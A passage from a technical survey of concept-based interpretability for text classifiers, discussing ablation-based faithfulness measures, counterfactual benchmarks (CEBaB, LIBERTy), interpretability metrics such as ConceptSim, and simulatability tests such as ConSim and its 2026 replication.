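All three measures compare one reconstruction with another and do not use the original hidden state h. In the earlier small SAE example, Sports led Business by 3.5 points for the original hidden state but by only 2.7 for the reconstruction. Removing a concept that contributes 3 points to this lead would flip the label of the reconstruction but not that of the original.

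One could instead subtract the concept's contribution from the original hidden state and run the upper layers on

h − (ĥ − ĥ∖j),

which keeps everything that the concepts failed to capture. The difference could be considerable for ClassifSAE, because its reconstruction uses only the reserved features and omits any others that support the same label as the concept under test. The ablation then removes a concept from a representation that has already lost its possible backups, so it may overstate how much the real classifier depends on that concept.

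Zero can also be an unnatural value for a concept's activation. It is natural in a TopK SAE, where most features are zero on most texts. But ICA centres its activations, so zero means an average amount of the concept, and setting a negative activation to zero adds some of the concept. If a concept's activation always lies between 5 and 7, setting it to zero produces a hidden state unlike any that the upper layers normally receive, and the label might change for that reason alone. Using the concept's average activation instead avoids strange inputs, but it measures the effect of having an unusual amount of the concept, which differs from the effect of removing it.

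Even a clean ablation tests only whether a prediction depends on a concept already present in the input, not whether adding that concept to another input would be enough to produce the same label. Bjøru, Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues (2025) calculate the probability that it would be enough, called the probability of sufficiency, for image classifiers in *A Framework for Causal Concept-based Model Explanations*.

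### Concepts that cover for each other

Suppose Sports leads by 5 points and two similar concepts contribute 4 points each. Removing either one leaves a lead of 1 point, so the label stays the same. Removing both puts Sports 3 points behind. Each concept has a label-flip rate of zero on this text, although together they decide the label. A low rate is therefore weak evidence that the classifier doesn't use an idea, especially if the extraction method often produces near-duplicates.

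Le Bail and colleagues test this by ablating groups of concepts in Pythia-1B on AG News. For each label, they ablate the top 25%, 50%, 70% and 100% of its assigned concepts, ranked by average activation, and leave the other labels' concepts intact. They measure the change in global accuracy each time and average it over the four labels.

As the share of ablated concepts grew, accuracy fell further and more steadily with ClassifSAE than with the other methods. Ablating the plain TopK SAE's concepts had a smaller effect than the other methods at first, but matched ClassifSAE once all of a label's concepts were ablated. Le Bail and colleagues conclude that ClassifSAE's concepts are less correlated, so ablating each one removes new information, whereas the plain SAE's concepts are redundant, so the remaining ones compensate until the last are ablated.

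That is a reasonable reading, but the order of removal could also explain the result. The plain SAE learned its features only for reconstruction, so those with the largest activations may have little to do with the label. Removing them first would then have little effect, whether or not the features are redundant. Removing the concepts in random order, or in pairs, would help distinguish the two explanations. The agreement at 100% is also not very informative, since deleting everything that favours Sports should damage recognition of Sports articles under almost any method.

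### Does HI-Concept find causes or create them?

HI-Concept's causality loss rewards large ablation effects, so its high scores on ablation measures are partly built in. Zhao and colleagues tested the contribution of each loss term by training without it:

| Training loss | Recovery accuracy | Average impact | Accuracy change |
|---|---|---|---|
| full HI-Concept | 99.90% | 0.058 | 10.54% |
| without the prediction loss | 68.00% | 0.035 | 17.41% |
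| without the auto-encoding loss | 93.46% | 0.028 | 6.11% |
| without the regularisers | 95.76% | 0.041 | 6.23% |
| without the causality loss | 99.92% | 0.029 | 2.95% |

The original table is labelled IMDB in its caption but BERT on AG News in the accompanying text. The figures for the full method match the paper's main results for BERT on AG News.

The version without the prediction loss has by far the largest accuracy change, but it is also the worst explanation, because it reproduces only 68% of the classifier's labels. Its average impact, which measures changes in the output probabilities, is lower than that of the full method. Many of its reconstructions may lie close to the border between two labels, where a small change in probability can change the label. Some of the accuracy change could also be improvement, since the measure ignores whether accuracy rises or falls, and 32% of the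 labels already differ from the classifier's, so removing a concept can correct some of them. A large ablation effect therefore means little unless recovery accuracy is also high, and Zhao and colleagues themselves say that these results cannot be trusted.

The causality loss passes that check. Adding it raised the accuracy change from 2.95% to 10.54% and hardly affected recovery. But the classifier was the same in both cases, so the loss can only have changed how the concepts divide up the hidden state, not how much the classifier depends on any given idea.

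The new division may well be better. If two concepts duplicate each other, merging them gives a larger and more accurate estimate of their effect. But the causality loss could also raise the score without revealing anything new about the classifier. It can move only the concept vectors, and a vector that moves closer to a direction common to many hidden states becomes active more often and more strongly, so setting it to zero has a larger effect. This fits the high activation rates of HI-Concept's concepts.

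The decoder g stays fixed at that stage, so the causality loss can't train it to exaggerate the concepts' effects on predictions. But the problem from the ice-cream example remains, because g may already have learned to translate an unused concept into features that the classifier uses.

SAEs can have this problem too, because the encoder that detects a feature and the decoder direction that represents it can differ. Suppose the classifier ignores the mark "(AFP) AFP" in the basketball report. Most stories with this mark are probably world news. An SAE feature could detect the mark, while its decoder direction, trained to rebuild the hidden states of these stories, also includes general signs of world news. Setting the feature to zero would remove those signs and could change the predicted label to Sports. The ablation would then seem to confirm that the mark caused the error. ClassifSAE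 may be more exposed to this problem than a plain SAE, because training its joint classifier favors features that predict the label.

If the altered hidden state is realistic, an ablation can show that the upper layers respond to a direction, but not that the direction's name describes what they respond to. Testing the name requires deleting what the name refers to from the text.

### Changing the input instead

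Goyal, Feder and colleagues (2019), in *Explaining Classifiers with Causal Concept Effect (CaCE)*, define the effect of a concept C that is either present or absent as

CaCE(C, f) = E[ f(x) | do(C = 1) ] − E[ f(x) | do(C = 0) ].

The do-operator stands for an intervention that adds the concept to the input or removes it, while leaving everything else unchanged. This differs from comparing inputs that happen to contain the concept with inputs that don't.

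Goyal and colleagues demonstrate the difference with a network trained to classify pictures of a single bar as horizontal or vertical. In the training data, 90% of the horizontal bars were red and 90% of the vertical ones were green. With enough data the network learned to ignore colour, and recolouring a bar did not change its prediction, so the causal effect of colour was zero. Yet if both orientations are equally common and the network makes no mistakes, it outputs "vertical" for 90% of green bars and 10% of red ones. Subtracting one rate from the other would put the effect of colour at 0.8. TCAV, which uses labelled examples to find a concept's direction, gave colour the maximum score of 1.0.

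Removing bad service from a restaurant review means rewriting the text, which is harder than recolouring a bar. In *CEBaB*, Abraham, D'Oosterlink and colleagues (2022) paid crowdworkers to make such edits, turning 2,299 reviews from the booking site OpenTable into a set of 15,089 texts. Each edit changed what a review says about food, service, ambiance or noise, making it positive, negative or absent. In their simplified example, a review praises the lobster and the decor but complains about a rude waiter, and the edited version describes the lobster as terrible.

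The difference between the classifier's outputs for the two versions is the individual causal concept effect:

ICaCE = f(edited text) − f(original text).

An explanation method has to predict this difference without access to the edited text. Its error is the average distance between the predicted and actual differences. Abraham and colleagues tested several methods, including adapted versions of TCAV and ConceptSHAP. Most did not beat a simple baseline that looks for another real review with the same combination of opinions as the edited one and uses the classifier's output for that review.

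### LIBERTy

CEBaB's texts are short, it covers only four concepts, and its edits depend on what annotators thought should change. Toker, Calderon and colleagues (2026), in *LIBERTy*, replaced the annotators with an explicit model of how the texts come about. Each concept gets its value from a formula that combines the concepts influencing it with random noise. In their dataset about nurses, for instance, the formula for years of experience is

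experience = round(0.8 × age + noise), limited to the range 0 to 2,

where both quantities have three levels. GPT-4o then writes a text from all the concept values, together with a persona and a template that make the texts more varied and realistic.

To create the counterfactual, Toker and colleagues change one concept, keep the noise, persona and template fixed, recompute every concept that depends on the changed one, and have GPT-4o write the text again. If the noise is 0.1 and age goes from the lowest level (24–32) to the highest (46–55), experience goes from round(0.1) = 0 (4–9 years) to round(1.7) = 2 (20–25 years). The new text describes an older and more experienced nurse. GPT-4o runs without random sampling, so chance differences in wording don't add to the effect.

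| Dataset | Texts | Labels to predict | Text pairs | Average words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Workplace violence | interviews with nurses | none, verbal, physical | 1,317 | 351 |
| Disease detection | posts on a medical forum | migraine, sinusitis, influenza | 932 | 311 |
| CV screening | personal statements | three levels of candidate quality | 998 | 313 |

Human annotators found 94.2% of the intended concept values in the texts, though only 84.7% in the CVs. They rated the counterfactuals' plausibility at 4.44 out of 5 on average.

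Toker and colleagues compared explanation methods on five classifiers: fine-tuned versions of DeBERTa, T5 and a small Qwen model, plus Llama 3.1 8B and GPT-4o without fine-tuning. They measured the error and also order-faithfulness, the share of comparisons in which a method ranks two concept changes in the same order as their actual effects. Random guessing would score about 0.5 on order-faithfulness.

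| Method | Error (lower is better) | Order-faithfulness |
|---|---|---|
| matching with a classifier fine-tuned on the task | 0.34 | 0.74 |
| matching on predicted concept values (two versions) | 0.44–0.45 | 0.69 |
| matching with general text encoders (two versions) | 0.49–0.51 | 0.64–0.65 |
| counterfactuals written by a language model | 0.55 | 0.49 |
| LEACE (disease detection only) | 0.65 | 0.46 |

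Matching methods search existing texts for those most similar to the original that have the desired concept value, then compare the classifier's outputs. The best-performing version measures similarity with a fine-tuned DeBERTa model, which probably gives it an advantage when the classifier is also a fine-tuned DeBERTa. Its error was 0.16 for that classifier, compared with 0.48 for GPT-4o.

The weak result for counterfactuals written by a language model is surprising, because earlier work had found them to be the best method on CEBaB. Toker and colleagues argue that language models and human annotators both make minimal edits, so on CEBaB the method mostly had to imitate the annotators. The benchmarks also measure different effects, since CEBaB's edits keep the other opinions fixed, while in LIBERTy a change of age can also alter experience. Someone who wants to know whether a classifier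 uses age itself might prefer edits that keep other attributes fixed.

The choice of prompt may also have slightly worsened the method's results. Toker and colleagues say that the best prompt told the model which concepts could change as a consequence, and they used it throughout. But in their comparison on CVs, a prompt listing all the concepts had a lower error (0.54 against 0.57). The difference is too small to put the method ahead of the best matching methods.

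### What the benchmarks imply for extracted concepts

ConceptSHAP produces one importance score per concept for the whole dataset, so Toker and colleagues tested it separately, on the three fine-tuned classifiers. Its average order-faithfulness was between 0.33 and 0.45 depending on the dataset, the lowest of any method and below the expected score of a random ranking. The best of the matching methods scored between 0.78 and 0.88.

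This is evidence against reading Shapley scores as causal effects, and it is consistent with what the scores measure, which is how much a concept helps to recover labels. The experiment did not test the concepts that ConceptSHAP itself discovers. The benchmark needs concepts with known names, so Toker and colleagues applied only ConceptSHAP's scoring step, using directions that TCAV had learned from labelled examples.

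LEACE is the closest method in the comparison to an ablation. It removes all the information about a concept that a linear classifier could read from a set of hidden states, and uses the change in output as the concept's effect. Its poor score suggests that the effect of removing a concept inside the network can be a poor estimate of the effect of changing the text. However, Toker and colleagues fitted LEACE to hidden states from the last layer and applied it to the embeddings at the bottom of the network, which may explain part of the poor score. Neither CEBaB nor LIBERTy tested HI-Concept or a sparse autoencoder, so we don't know how well the effects of ablating their concepts match the effects of changing the text.

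Text pairs can measure how much a classifier depends on a named concept without any extraction method. On the CVs, changing the applicant's gender shifted GPT-4o's label probabilities by a total of 0.208 on average, compared with 0.432 for DeBERTa. Toker and colleagues suggest that GPT-4o's later training made it less sensitive to demographic details. But this pattern isn't general, because in the nurse interviews race affected GPT-4o's predictions more than any other classifier's.

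Extracted concepts rarely come with a formula for generating texts, so researchers would have to edit existing texts and check the edits. In *LLM Explainability with Counterfactual Chains and Causal Graphs* (Nussbaum-Hoffer, Calderon and colleagues, 2026), a language model rewrites a text to change one concept. The method accepts the rewrite only if that concept changed as intended and no more than one or two others changed. Otherwise, the model tries again, up to five times. The same model identifies which concepts changed, so the check can miss side effects.

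Editing the text doesn't show which hidden direction carried the effect, so researchers could also intervene on the concept. For the basketball report, they would first delete "(AFP) AFP" and check whether the label changes to Sports and the World concept's activation falls. If both happen, they would restore the concept's old activation in the new hidden state, changing nothing else. If the label returned to World, that would be good evidence that the mark influenced the classifier through that concept. If the label stayed at Sports, the mark would still matter, but the concept alone would not explain how.

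## Can people understand and use the extracted concepts?

An extraction method returns each concept as a direction, which for Pythia-1B is a list of 2,048 numbers. Someone has to describe that direction in words before the concept can explain anything. A concept may help recover the labels, and removing it may change many of them, but it can still be useless as an explanation if its description is wrong or too vague.

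### How a direction gets a description

The most direct way to describe a concept is to show the texts that activate it most strongly. Readers then have to work out what the texts share, which can be hard. For one of the four concepts that Yeh and colleagues extracted from their IMDB classifier, the nearest excerpts include "remember awaiting return of the jedi with almost" and "better than most sequels for tv movies i hate". Yeh and colleagues interpreted the concept as discussion of a film's plot without direct praise or criticism. Someone else might see comparisons with other films, or no common theme.

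Lists of words are quicker to read, as are word clouds, which show the most important words in the largest type. A concept from the summary token describes the whole text, so finding the words behind it takes an extra step. COCKATIEL blanks out words and measures how far the concept's activation falls. Zhao and colleagues trace the activation back through BERT's layers to score each word. In the ConSim study, Poché and colleagues ran common words through the classifier one at a time and listed the five with the highest activations. This takes very little compute, but the list can't include phrases such as "not bad".

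A good word list can show that a classifier relies on something its label doesn't suggest. One classifier in the ConSim study, a version of the language model T5, predicts a person's occupation from a short biography. One of its NMF concepts that count towards "dentist" has the words "dentistry", "dentist", "dental", "tooth" and "teeth", which add little to the label. Another has "patel", "bangalore", "delhi", "nagar" and "india". If that description is right, the classifier treats signs of an Indian background as evidence that someone is a dentist, which a developer would want to know.

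One of HI-Concept's lists for AG News contains "NBA", "football", "Yankees" and "NFL", and is clearly about American sports. Another list is ambiguous. It begins with "update", "us", "fed", "wal", "op", "u", "stocks" and "oil", and Zhao and colleagues describe it as world news with an emphasis on global finance, though "Business" seems just as good a name. One of the ConceptSHAP lists includes "gt" and "lt", which are probably left over from the HTML codes for > and <.

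A third option is to give the strongest examples to a language model and have it write a label. Poché and colleagues call this the most popular solution in research on the internal workings of networks, though an expensive one. The result reads well, but it generalises from the strongest examples to every text that activates the concept. Kerrigan and colleagues show why this is risky, using two SAE features from their AG News classifier:

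| Strongest activations | Weaker activations |
|---|---|
| nuclear weapons and atomic bombs | troops sent to Afghanistan and Iraq, a threat coming from Pakistan, a prime minister returning to politics |
| the Space Shuttle | a probe passing Venus, Star Trek fans, someone "shuttled" from one place to another |

A language model that saw only the left-hand column would presumably choose the labels "nuclear weapons" and "Space Shuttle", and both would be wrong for many of the texts on the right. Kerrigan and colleagues say this pattern is common. It matters for classifiers because an activation rate or a conditional label-flip rate usually counts weak activations as well as strong ones. Their tool, SAEfarer, lets users view examples from any range of activations, and a labelling model could receive the same spread of examples.

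A label can also be too broad if the feature misses many texts about the labelled idea. If a feature is active on only half of all basketball stories, its strongest examples will still be about basketball, so "basketball" will look like the right name. Le Bail and colleagues distinguish precision, how often texts that activate a concept contain the idea, from recall, how often texts that contain the idea activate the concept. They concentrate on precision because measuring recall requires texts already labelled for the idea.

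### ConceptSim and SentenceSim

Le Bail and colleagues wanted a measure of interpretability that needs no human raters, whose judgements are hard to reproduce, and no language model as a judge, whose verdicts depend on the prompt. Their answer is ConceptSim. If the texts that activate a concept share an idea, the reasoning goes, they should resemble one another. For each concept j, they

1. record its activation on every text in a held-out test set;
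2. split these activations into two clusters, high and low, with the Jenks natural breaks method, which chooses the cut-off that leaves the least variance within the clusters;
3. turn each text in the high cluster into a vector, its embedding, with a separate language model trained to give similar sentences similar vectors;
4. average the cosine similarity of these embeddings over all pairs of texts.

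In symbols, if N texts are in the high cluster and e(s) is the embedding of text s,

ConceptSim(j) = [2 / (N(N − 1))] · Σ cos(e(s), e(s′)), summed over all pairs of different texts.

The cosine similarity of two vectors is their inner product divided by the product of their lengths. It is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. The clustering replaces a cut-off at zero because many small activations are only noise.

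Take five invented headlines and a concept that responds to basketball. The embeddings here have two numbers instead of hundreds.

| Headline | Activation | Embedding |
|---|---|---|
| A. Lithuania stuns US basketball team | 3.0 | (1, 0) |
| B. Lakers win game five in overtime | 2.5 | (0.8, 0.6) |
| C. Pistons level the series | 2.0 | (0.6, 0.8) |
| D. Oil prices fall again | 0.2 | not needed |
| E. New phone goes on sale | 0 | not needed |

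Cutting between 0.2 and 2.0 gives the smallest total squared deviation within the two clusters, 0.52, compared with 2.55 for the next best cut, between 2.0 and 2.5. Headlines A, B and C therefore count as activating the concept. Their embeddings have length 1, so their cosines equal their inner products, which are 0.8 for A and B, 0.6 for A and C, and 0.96 for B and C. The concept's score is the average of these, about 0.79.

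To get one number for a whole set of concepts, Le Bail and colleagues average the scores, weighting each concept by its number of pairs. They then subtract the average similarity of texts in the dataset and divide by the standard deviation, because tweets may be more or less similar to each other than film reviews are. A score of 0 means texts sharing a concept are no more alike than two random texts. No method averaged above 0.47 across the four datasets for any classifier, which is less than half a standard deviation better than random pairs.

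SentenceSim compares pairs of texts instead of evaluating single concepts. It represents each text by its p most active concepts. SentenceSim(k) is the average similarity between a text and the texts that share exactly k of these concepts with it, averaged over all texts. If the concepts are good, it should rise with k. Suppose p = 2, and the most active concepts are "basketball" and "Olympics" for headline A but "basketball" and "play-offs" for B and C. The similarity is 0.96 between B and C, 0.8 between A and B, and 0.6 between A and C. Only B and C share both concepts, so SentenceSim(2) is 0.96. A shares one concept with each of the others, so the averages for one shared concept are 0.7 for A, 0.8 for B and 0.6 for C, and SentenceSim(1) is 0.7.

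Le Bail and colleagues use p = 5, which suits their own method poorly because an average text has only about two active ClassifSAE concepts. The rest of the text's set must be concepts with zero activation, so it means little when two texts share them.

### What ConceptSim can miss

ConceptSim is high whenever a concept's texts share a topic, even if the concept picks out nothing more specific within that topic. Suppose two Sports articles have an average similarity of 0.3, and two random articles 0.1. A concept active on a random tenth of the Sports articles would score about 0.3, the same as a concept for Sports as a whole. A concept for lawsuits, with texts from Sports, Business and Sci/Tech, might score only 0.2, although it would be easier to name and more informative than the random tenth. A useful control would be the ConceptSim of random groups of texts with the same label. Only a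 score above that level would be evidence that a concept captures ideas more specific than the labels.

ConceptSim also depends on how the embedding model measures similarity. A feature that responded only to the mark "(AFP) AFP" from the basketball report would be easy to understand, but its ConceptSim would probably be low because the mark appears in stories on many subjects. Sarcasm and negation pose the same problem in film reviews, since the embedding model may group reviews by the kind of film they discuss. ConceptSim is therefore probably better suited to AG News, where the labels are topics, than to sentiment or offensive language.

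Rarely active concepts also have an advantage, because a handful of texts can easily be alike by chance or because they are near-copies of one another. Weighting by pairs is meant to prevent this. A concept active on 10 texts has 45 pairs, while one active on 1,000 has 499,500, so the rare concept has almost no influence on the overall score. However, this weighting lets broad concepts dominate. If one of 20 concepts were active on half of the 7,600 AG News test articles and the others on 5% each, the broad concept would supply 84% of the pairs, and the overall score would mostly reflect that concept. For a user who plans to read all 20 concepts, a plain average with a minimum number of texts per concept might be more informative.

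The main support for this kind of measure comes from *Evaluating Readability and Faithfulness of Concept-based Explanations* (Li et al., 2024). According to Le Bail and colleagues, that paper used cosine similarity to assess how interpretable concepts are and found a strong correlation with human annotations. ConceptSim adds the clustering step, so the correlation supports the general approach more than it supports ConceptSim itself.

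### What happened when researchers asked people

Zhao and colleagues tested HI-Concept with four volunteers, all PhD students in AI-related areas. The test used 100 AG News articles and the labels BERT had predicted for them. For each article, a volunteer chose up to three words that were most likely to have caused the label. Two volunteers seem to have answered for each article. Their agreement was moderate, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.41 (0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement).

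The researchers then computed an impact score for every word the volunteers had picked. For each of the three most active concepts in the article, they multiplied the concept's activation by the word's contribution to it, then added up the results. The average score was 0.83 for HI-Concept and 0.41 for ConceptSHAP. For a Business article about Google's share price, the volunteers picked "devalued", "shares", "price" and "google", and HI-Concept highlighted all four.

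This is evidence that HI-Concept highlights words that look plausible to people, but the study could not test whether the volunteers understood the concepts because it never showed them any. Plausible words may also not be the ones the classifier used. Hardly anyone would pick "(AFP)" as the cause of the label World, so a method that correctly highlighted it would score lower. A method could also raise its average score by highlighting more words in every article. The average score of the words that no volunteer picked would show whether this happened, but Zhao and colleagues report only the average for the words they did pick.

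Yeh and colleagues showed people the concepts and asked them to name shapes, but in artificial images rather than text. The 20 participants were graduate students with some knowledge of machine learning, and only eight of them tested each method.

Yeh and colleagues counted how many of the five relevant shapes each participant identified and how often participants gave the most popular answer. For k-means clustering, an average of 4.75 of a participant's five answers matched the most popular ones, but participants identified only 3.75 of the relevant shapes on average. For ACE, an older method that clusters pieces of images, the figures were 4.63 and 3.0. Yeh and colleagues attributed these shortfalls to concepts that repeated a shape, mixed two shapes or, as with one k-means concept, showed a shape unrelated to the labels. People can therefore agree about what a concept means even if it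 is irrelevant to the classifier's task, so agreement among readers or a high ConceptSim can't replace testing whether the classifier uses the concept.

Kerrigan and colleagues tried SAEfarer with five PhD students who research machine learning interpretability or explainability. After a tutorial and some practice, each student spent 30 minutes exploring an SAE for an AG News classifier and then gave feedback. They rated the tool's usability at 79 out of 100 on average, which counts as "good" on a standard scale.

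Some students were less happy with the features themselves. One called SAEfarer a nice tool but thought it would be "limited by the quality of the SAEs". Some features had no clear meaning, and others did not respond as expected when the students typed in test sentences. This was partly because the tool showed only a few words around each activation, though the rest of the article can also affect it. Students also found features with high error rates where the classifier's confusion looked reasonable, but without the full article they couldn't tell whether the classifier or the dataset's label was wrong.

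AG News does have that last problem. Zhao and colleagues show an article about the US basketball team's Olympic quarter-final against Spain, which the dataset labels World but BERT classified as Sports. HI-Concept highlighted "dream team", "game" and the names of the countries. BERT's label is arguably better, and the dataset labels a report on the US team's loss to Lithuania as Sports. Readable concepts can therefore help people find mistakes in the data as well as in the classifier.

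### ConSim: a language model in place of the reader

None of these three studies measured whether people can predict what a text classifier will do once they have seen its concepts. This ability is called simulatability, and it is perhaps the most direct test of an explanation. Testing many methods on many people would be very expensive, so in ConSim Poché and colleagues replaced the people with a language model, which they call the simulator. Each test has three phases:

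1. In the initial phase, the simulator receives a description of the task. It may also receive a global explanation, which lists the important concepts for each label and the words that describe them.
2. In the learning phase, it receives 20 texts with the classifier's predictions, and possibly a local explanation of which concepts mattered in each text. Some tests leave this phase out.
3. In the evaluation phase, it has to predict the classifier's labels for 20 new texts. It gets no explanations here, because they could give the answer away.

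The score is the share of the new texts on which the simulator's answer matches the classifier's label. If the classifier were right 95% of the time, a simulator could score 95% by ignoring the explanation and giving the correct labels. Poché and colleagues therefore chose the texts so that the classifier is wrong on half of them, which means a simulator that always gives the correct label scores about 50%. In some tests they also replaced labels such as "surgeon" with anonymous ones such as "Class_0", so that the simulator could not rely on what the labels mean.

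The main experiment used GPT-4o-mini as the simulator and covered 24,560 combinations of dataset, classifier, extraction method, prompt and other settings (an appendix gives 23,360). It cost about seven dollars. Scores from different settings are not comparable, so Poché and colleagues treated each setting as a vote. If NMF scored higher than PCA in one setting, that setting counted as a vote for NMF over PCA. A method's final rank depends on how many other methods it beat or tied with once the votes were counted.

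NMF came first, and SAEs and ICA tied for second. A baseline that treats each neuron as a concept came next, followed by giving the simulator no explanation. PCA and SVD came last, so on the whole their concepts hindered the simulator more than they helped it. Poché and colleagues suggest that NMF and SAEs did well because their activations are sparse and their concepts have no negative end. A PCA concept needs a list of words for each end, which is more to read and harder to apply.

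Single neurons ranked surprisingly high, given how many unrelated things one neuron can respond to. But they did best in the classifiers with an added ReLU, which acts on each coordinate separately and so favors features that line up with individual neurons.

There are several reasons to be cautious about the order of the top methods. NMF could run only on the classifiers with the ReLU. The SAE was an older type with an L1 penalty, and Poché and colleagues think its results are probably underestimates. Ranks also don't show margins, and a method can come first by winning slightly more than half the votes against each rival. Poché and colleagues also acknowledge that there is no proof that human readers would rank the methods the same way.

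The most worrying result is that explanations improved the simulator's score only when the labels were anonymous. When the simulator was given the real label names, explanations made no detectable difference. Poché and colleagues suspected that GPT-4o-mini was classifying the texts itself and ignoring the concepts.

### The 2026 replication

Poché, Jourdan and colleagues (2026), two of whom had worked on the original study, repeated the experiment and investigated this suspicion in *Limitations of Automated Simulatability*. They used four open models with up to 15 billion parameters as simulators, added AG News and a dataset of fine-grained emotions, and based each score on 100 predictions instead of 20. Their classifiers had no added ReLU, so the hidden states could contain negative numbers, and they replaced NMF with Semi-NMF, a variant that accepts them.

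The replication produced broadly the same ranking as the original study. With the original prompt format and Qwen-3.5-9B as the simulator, the SAE came first, followed by ICA and Semi-NMF. All three ranked above no explanation, and PCA and SVD were again near the bottom. The positions of the leading methods changed, but the classifiers and the factorisation were also different, so the replication doesn't show which of the three is best.

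It also gave strong evidence of the shortcut. Prompts containing only the task and the label names, with no examples or explanation, still scored above 70% on several datasets. A simulator that got every label right would have scored only 50%, so reaching 70% also required matching at least 40% of the classifier's mistakes. A simulator could do this without knowing anything about the classifier, because some texts are misleading enough to fool two different models in the same way, and some of the "mistakes" may be errors in the dataset.

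The simulators classified the text themselves instead of simulating the classifier, most clearly on IMDB. Without examples, every simulator gave the correct sentiment for more than 90% of the reviews, but across all prompts they agreed with the classifier on only 45% to 53%. Explicitly telling them to reproduce the classifier's output, even when they disagreed with it, generally lowered the scores.

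The content of the explanation made surprisingly little difference to the scores. In a task with the labels dentist, physician and surgeon, the SAE's first concept for "dentist" had words such as "D.D.S.", "Dentistry" and "teeth". SVD's first concept had "Scholarship", "Ph.D.", "Professor" and "Faculty", which counted against "dentist", and SVD gave no important concept for "surgeon". Yet the average score was 71.2% with either method. Compared with the same prompt without concepts, adding them generally raised scores by one to three percentage points for three of the four simulators, but lowered them for the weakest, Llama-3.1-8B.

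Making the labels anonymous prevents this shortcut but allows another, which Poché and colleagues demonstrated with a baseline they call classes-as-concepts, where every concept is the name of a label. When the real names are visible, the explanation for the prediction "surgeon" is the concept "surgeon", which adds nothing, and the scores were practically the same as with no explanation. When the labels are anonymous, the explanation links Class_0 to "surgeon", so the simulator can again classify the texts itself.

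This empty explanation, a key to the anonymous labels with no information about the classifier, beat every real method. Its average score was 13.8 percentage points above no explanation and 2.2 points above the SAE, so the SAE's gain with anonymous labels was between 11 and 12 points. Much of the apparent benefit of real concepts may also come from helping the simulator identify the labels. A simulator can identify an anonymous label from the NMF concept with "dentist" and "teeth" almost as well as from the label's name. Replacing the label names inside the descriptions wouldn't help much, because "teeth" would still be there.

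Tests with anonymous labels thus favour explanations that a good set of concepts should avoid, such as "World, because World", which only repeats the label. The concept about Indian names and places reveals more about the classifier, but it is little help in working out which anonymous label means "dentist". A method that found only such concepts might rank low in ConSim.

Some of the original findings still hold. PCA and SVD did badly in both studies, and the SAE still scored 1.3 to 1.8 points higher than each of the other extraction methods when the label names were visible, a statistically significant lead. The SAE's concepts can't have gained this lead by revealing the label names, because the simulator already had them. But the lead is too small to matter much in practice, and it was measured only with Qwen-3.5-9B, so it may not hold for other simulators, let alone for people.

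Simple word lists also did well in both studies. In the original, they usually beat labels that the language model o1 had proposed in advance and the researchers then matched to the concepts. In the replication, they beat labels written by a language model in five of the six kinds of prompt that contained concepts. Three of those kinds had anonymous labels, where a list of typical words may make it easier to work out what each label stands for, but word lists also did better when the names were visible. A developer with limited time could reasonably start with word lists and add written labels only where a list makes no sense.

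The simulators' answers rarely changed in the replication, but this does not prove that they ignored the explanations. None of them reasoned step by step before answering, and stronger models might make better use of the concepts. Explanations helped most on the emotion dataset, where the simulator had to distinguish emotions as close as anger and annoyance, and where the classifier was often wrong. Poché and colleagues recommend using difficult or unfamiliar tasks of this kind, testing several simulators, and including classes-as-concepts as a standard baseline.

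A study with people instead of a language model would still need such tasks, because most people can tell a positive film review from a negative one without the extracted concepts. The study would be more informative if it used texts whose correct label people disagree about, and if it compared the extracted concepts both with label names alone and with no explanation.

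## Which methods do best when tested side by side?

ConSim ranked NMF, SAEs and ICA above PCA and SVD, but it did not include ConceptSHAP, HI-Concept or the SAEs adapted to classification. The papers that introduced HI-Concept and ClassifSAE cover those methods between them. HI-Concept has the largest average causal effect in both papers. ClassifSAE appears only in its own paper, where it scores highest on interpretability.

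### HI-Concept's 2023 comparison

Zhao and colleagues extracted ten concepts from each of three classifiers, for both IMDB and AG News. The classifiers were a six-layer transformer trained from scratch, BERT, and T5, a language model that writes its label as a word. They compared HI-Concept with ConceptSHAP, PCA, k-means and β-TCVAE, a neural network that learns to compress hidden states into a few independent units. Accuracy change is the average change in recovery accuracy when one concept is removed. The results for AG News with the two pretrained models were:

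| Method | BERT, recovery accuracy | BERT, accuracy change | T5, recovery accuracy | T5, accuracy change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| β-TCVAE | 92.30% | 5.32% | 0.00% | 0.00% |
| k-means | 86.83% | 7.15% | 24.87% | 1.49% |
| PCA | 99.79% | 0.01% | 97.38% | 0.01% |
| ConceptSHAP | 93.46% | 4.44% | 0.00% | 0.00% |
| HI-Concept | 99.90% | 10.54% | 99.46% | 52.20% |

HI-Concept had the largest accuracy change in all six combinations of classifier and dataset, but not always the best recovery. For BERT on IMDB, it recovered 94.53% of the labels, compared with 98.69% for k-means.

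The zeros for T5 are strange, because a reconstruction that always produced the same label would score about 25% on AG News. T5's output can be any of 32,128 vocabulary entries, which Zhao and colleagues reduced to the label words plus "Other". A score of 0% probably means that T5's output was "Other" for every article, because the reconstructions were too unlike real hidden states to produce a label. PCA recovered 97% with the same number of dimensions, so the hidden states were not too complex for ten concepts.

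This also casts doubt on HI-Concept's accuracy change of 52.20%. In a later version of the study, *Explaining Language Model Predictions with High-Impact Concepts* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2024), the researchers switched on the concepts one at a time, starting with the most important. T5 recovered no labels with up to five of HI-Concept's concepts, 50% with six and 99.5% with seven. This is a sudden jump, although the researchers describe HI-Concept's improvement as gradual. T5 apparently needs a nearly complete reconstruction to produce any label, so removing a single concept may change the output by breaking the reconstruction, regardless of what the concept means.

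PCA's first concept alone recovered 97.4% of T5's labels, yet removing any one concept changed almost nothing. Perhaps the upper layers also received information about the label from the hidden states of other tokens. If so, the ablations are weak evidence about PCA's concepts.

The later version added Llama 7B, which classified texts from examples in its prompt. ConceptSHAP recovered less than 20% of the labels on both AG News and IMDB. PCA recovered 85% on AG News and 95% on IMDB, compared with 82% and 88% for HI-Concept. But removing one of PCA's concepts changed recovery by only 0.03 percentage points, compared with about 28 for HI-Concept.

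Zhao and colleagues also tested whether the concepts help people predict a classifier's output. Participants guessed the labels the classifier had given to 100 AG News articles, then guessed again with highlighted words and topic keywords added. Their accuracy rose from 72.5% to 80.5% with HI-Concept's explanations but fell to 68.5% with ConceptSHAP's. Seeing the articles twice would presumably help with either method, so it cannot explain the difference between them. However, unlike in ConSim, participants saw an explanation of the same prediction they had to guess, and keywords such as "NBA" and "football" can reveal the label.

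### The ClassifSAE benchmark

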